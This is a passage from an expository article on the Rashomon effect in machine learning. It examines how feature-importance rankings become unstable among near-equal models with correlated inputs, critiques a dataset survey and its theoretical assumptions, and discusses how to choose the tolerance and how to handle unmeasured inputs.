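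This is less misleading than an arbitrary order, though an average over models may not describe any of them, as Bensmail's gene panels showed. Getting a stable order can also take many models. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed between two fitted models 48% of the time. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 30%. Caraker and colleagues report that the disagreement vanished at 50 models, but they had only 50 models to average, so this probably isn't evidence that 50 are enough. By their formula, reducing the disagreement to 5% would take about 120 models.

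Changing only the seed also shows only part of the uncertainty. Without random subsampling, the boosted-tree program XGBoost gave the same ranking for all 50 seeds. If gene B happens to fit one study's patients better than gene A does, averaging over seeds could put gene B first with little apparent uncertainty.

The choice among near-equal models could matter for a bank that has to explain its refusals. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income and fitted 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason given would have depended on which model the bank used.

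### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they fitted 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and looked at pairs of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if the order of at least one such pair differed from the majority order in more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20). Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

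The paper describes 68% as a cautious lower limit, because a survey with only 20 models misses many pairs close to the 10% line. But the survey can also overcount. By the paper's own calculation, a pair that truly reverses only 5% of the time still has a 7.5% chance of being counted. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they were independent, it would have about a 90% chance of being called unstable, which may partly explain why larger datasets did so badly. The paper's introduction also describes the 68% as datasets where the most important input changes, but one reversed pair doesn't mean that the top of the ranking changes.

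The paper's abstract is also broader than the theorem. It extends the result to all strongly correlated inputs, but the result holds only if the models also disagree about the inputs' order of importance. In the breast cancer data, two inputs with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance changed order only 2% of the time. A dataset of 32,581 loans had three correlated pairs, and none was unstable.

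Other results in the paper need further assumptions. The claim that retraining reverses a pair's order half the time assumes that the two inputs are exactly symmetric, meaning that swapping them would leave the data's distribution unchanged. For boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues derive that the first input chosen from a correlated pair gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. They assume that importance is proportional to how often the trees use an input, and that the first input chosen absorbs all the signal the two share. At a correlation of 0.95, the formula predicts a ratio of 10.3. When they counted how often trees used each input in simulations, the ratio was 2.2 for trees with a single test and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. They call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction.

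The paper also assumes that the lasso keeps exactly one input from every correlated group, but the lasso can keep all three correlated inputs in Zhao and Yu's example.

### Choosing the tolerance

No rule determines the right tolerance. Ewald and colleagues chose 5% because it is commonly used, and they did not test how the choice affects their sets of near-equal models. Arslan and colleagues note that analysts rarely know a suitable value in advance, and that too large a value can produce billions of trees. Listing trees in order of score avoids this because an analyst can stop after the best thousand, but that cutoff is just as arbitrary.

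A very small tolerance makes the set look more certain than it is, because the errors are themselves estimates. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, calculate how much to widen the tolerance so that the set from a sample very probably contains every model that is truly near-equal. For an error measured between 0 and 1, the extra amount is

√(ln(C/δ) / 2n)

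where n is the number of observations, C is an upper limit on the number of truly near-equal models, and δ is the accepted probability of missing any of them. With 1,000 observations, up to a million models and δ = 0.05, this comes to 0.09, or nine percentage points of misclassification. With 10,000 observations it is still 0.03. The formula covers the worst case, so smaller margins may often be enough, but a tolerance of a fraction of a point would be hard to defend with samples of this size.

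### Sets too large to list

With only ten yes/no inputs and trees up to four levels deep, the near-equal set can contain more than 10¹² trees. In the earlier example of ten groups of near-copies, 9,765,625 selections of one input per group were all within 2% of the best.

Even a complete list can mislead an analyst who only counts how often inputs appear. In the example of ten groups, each relevant input appears in a fifth of the selections, as often as each of its four proxies. Noise can also appear often. If the analyst adds a column of random numbers, x₄, to the three-input example, each of the three good selections stays good with x₄ included, so there are now six and x₄ is in half of them. Limiting the number of inputs, as Liu and Lodi do, or penalizing each leaf, as Arslan and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

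### Models of the measured inputs

Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that because so many models are equally good, researchers can't determine which one generated the data. The true model may not even be among them, since they use only the inputs that someone measured.

Donnelly and colleagues show this with credit data from the company FICO. When the models could use only the share of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance, the range of that input's importance was clearly above zero, so it seemed to matter for predicting default. After the researchers added other inputs, the range included zero, but an external risk score stayed important as they added more.

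They also propose a way to account for unmeasured inputs. For each combination of fixed values that the unmeasured inputs could take, the best prediction is a model that uses only the measured inputs. The analyst supplies an upper limit on the error of all these models over the whole dataset, and includes every model below that limit in the set. With adjustments for sampling error and for the way importance is measured, the range of an input's importance across the set contains its true importance with high probability.

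The data can't show whether the analyst chose the right error limit, and the right limit may be very high. Lab B never measured gene A, so each of these models would be a constant there. The most accurate constant has an error of 2.00, compared with 1.02 for Lab B's model. To include even that constant, Lab B would have to accept models that predict no better than guessing the average marker level every time.
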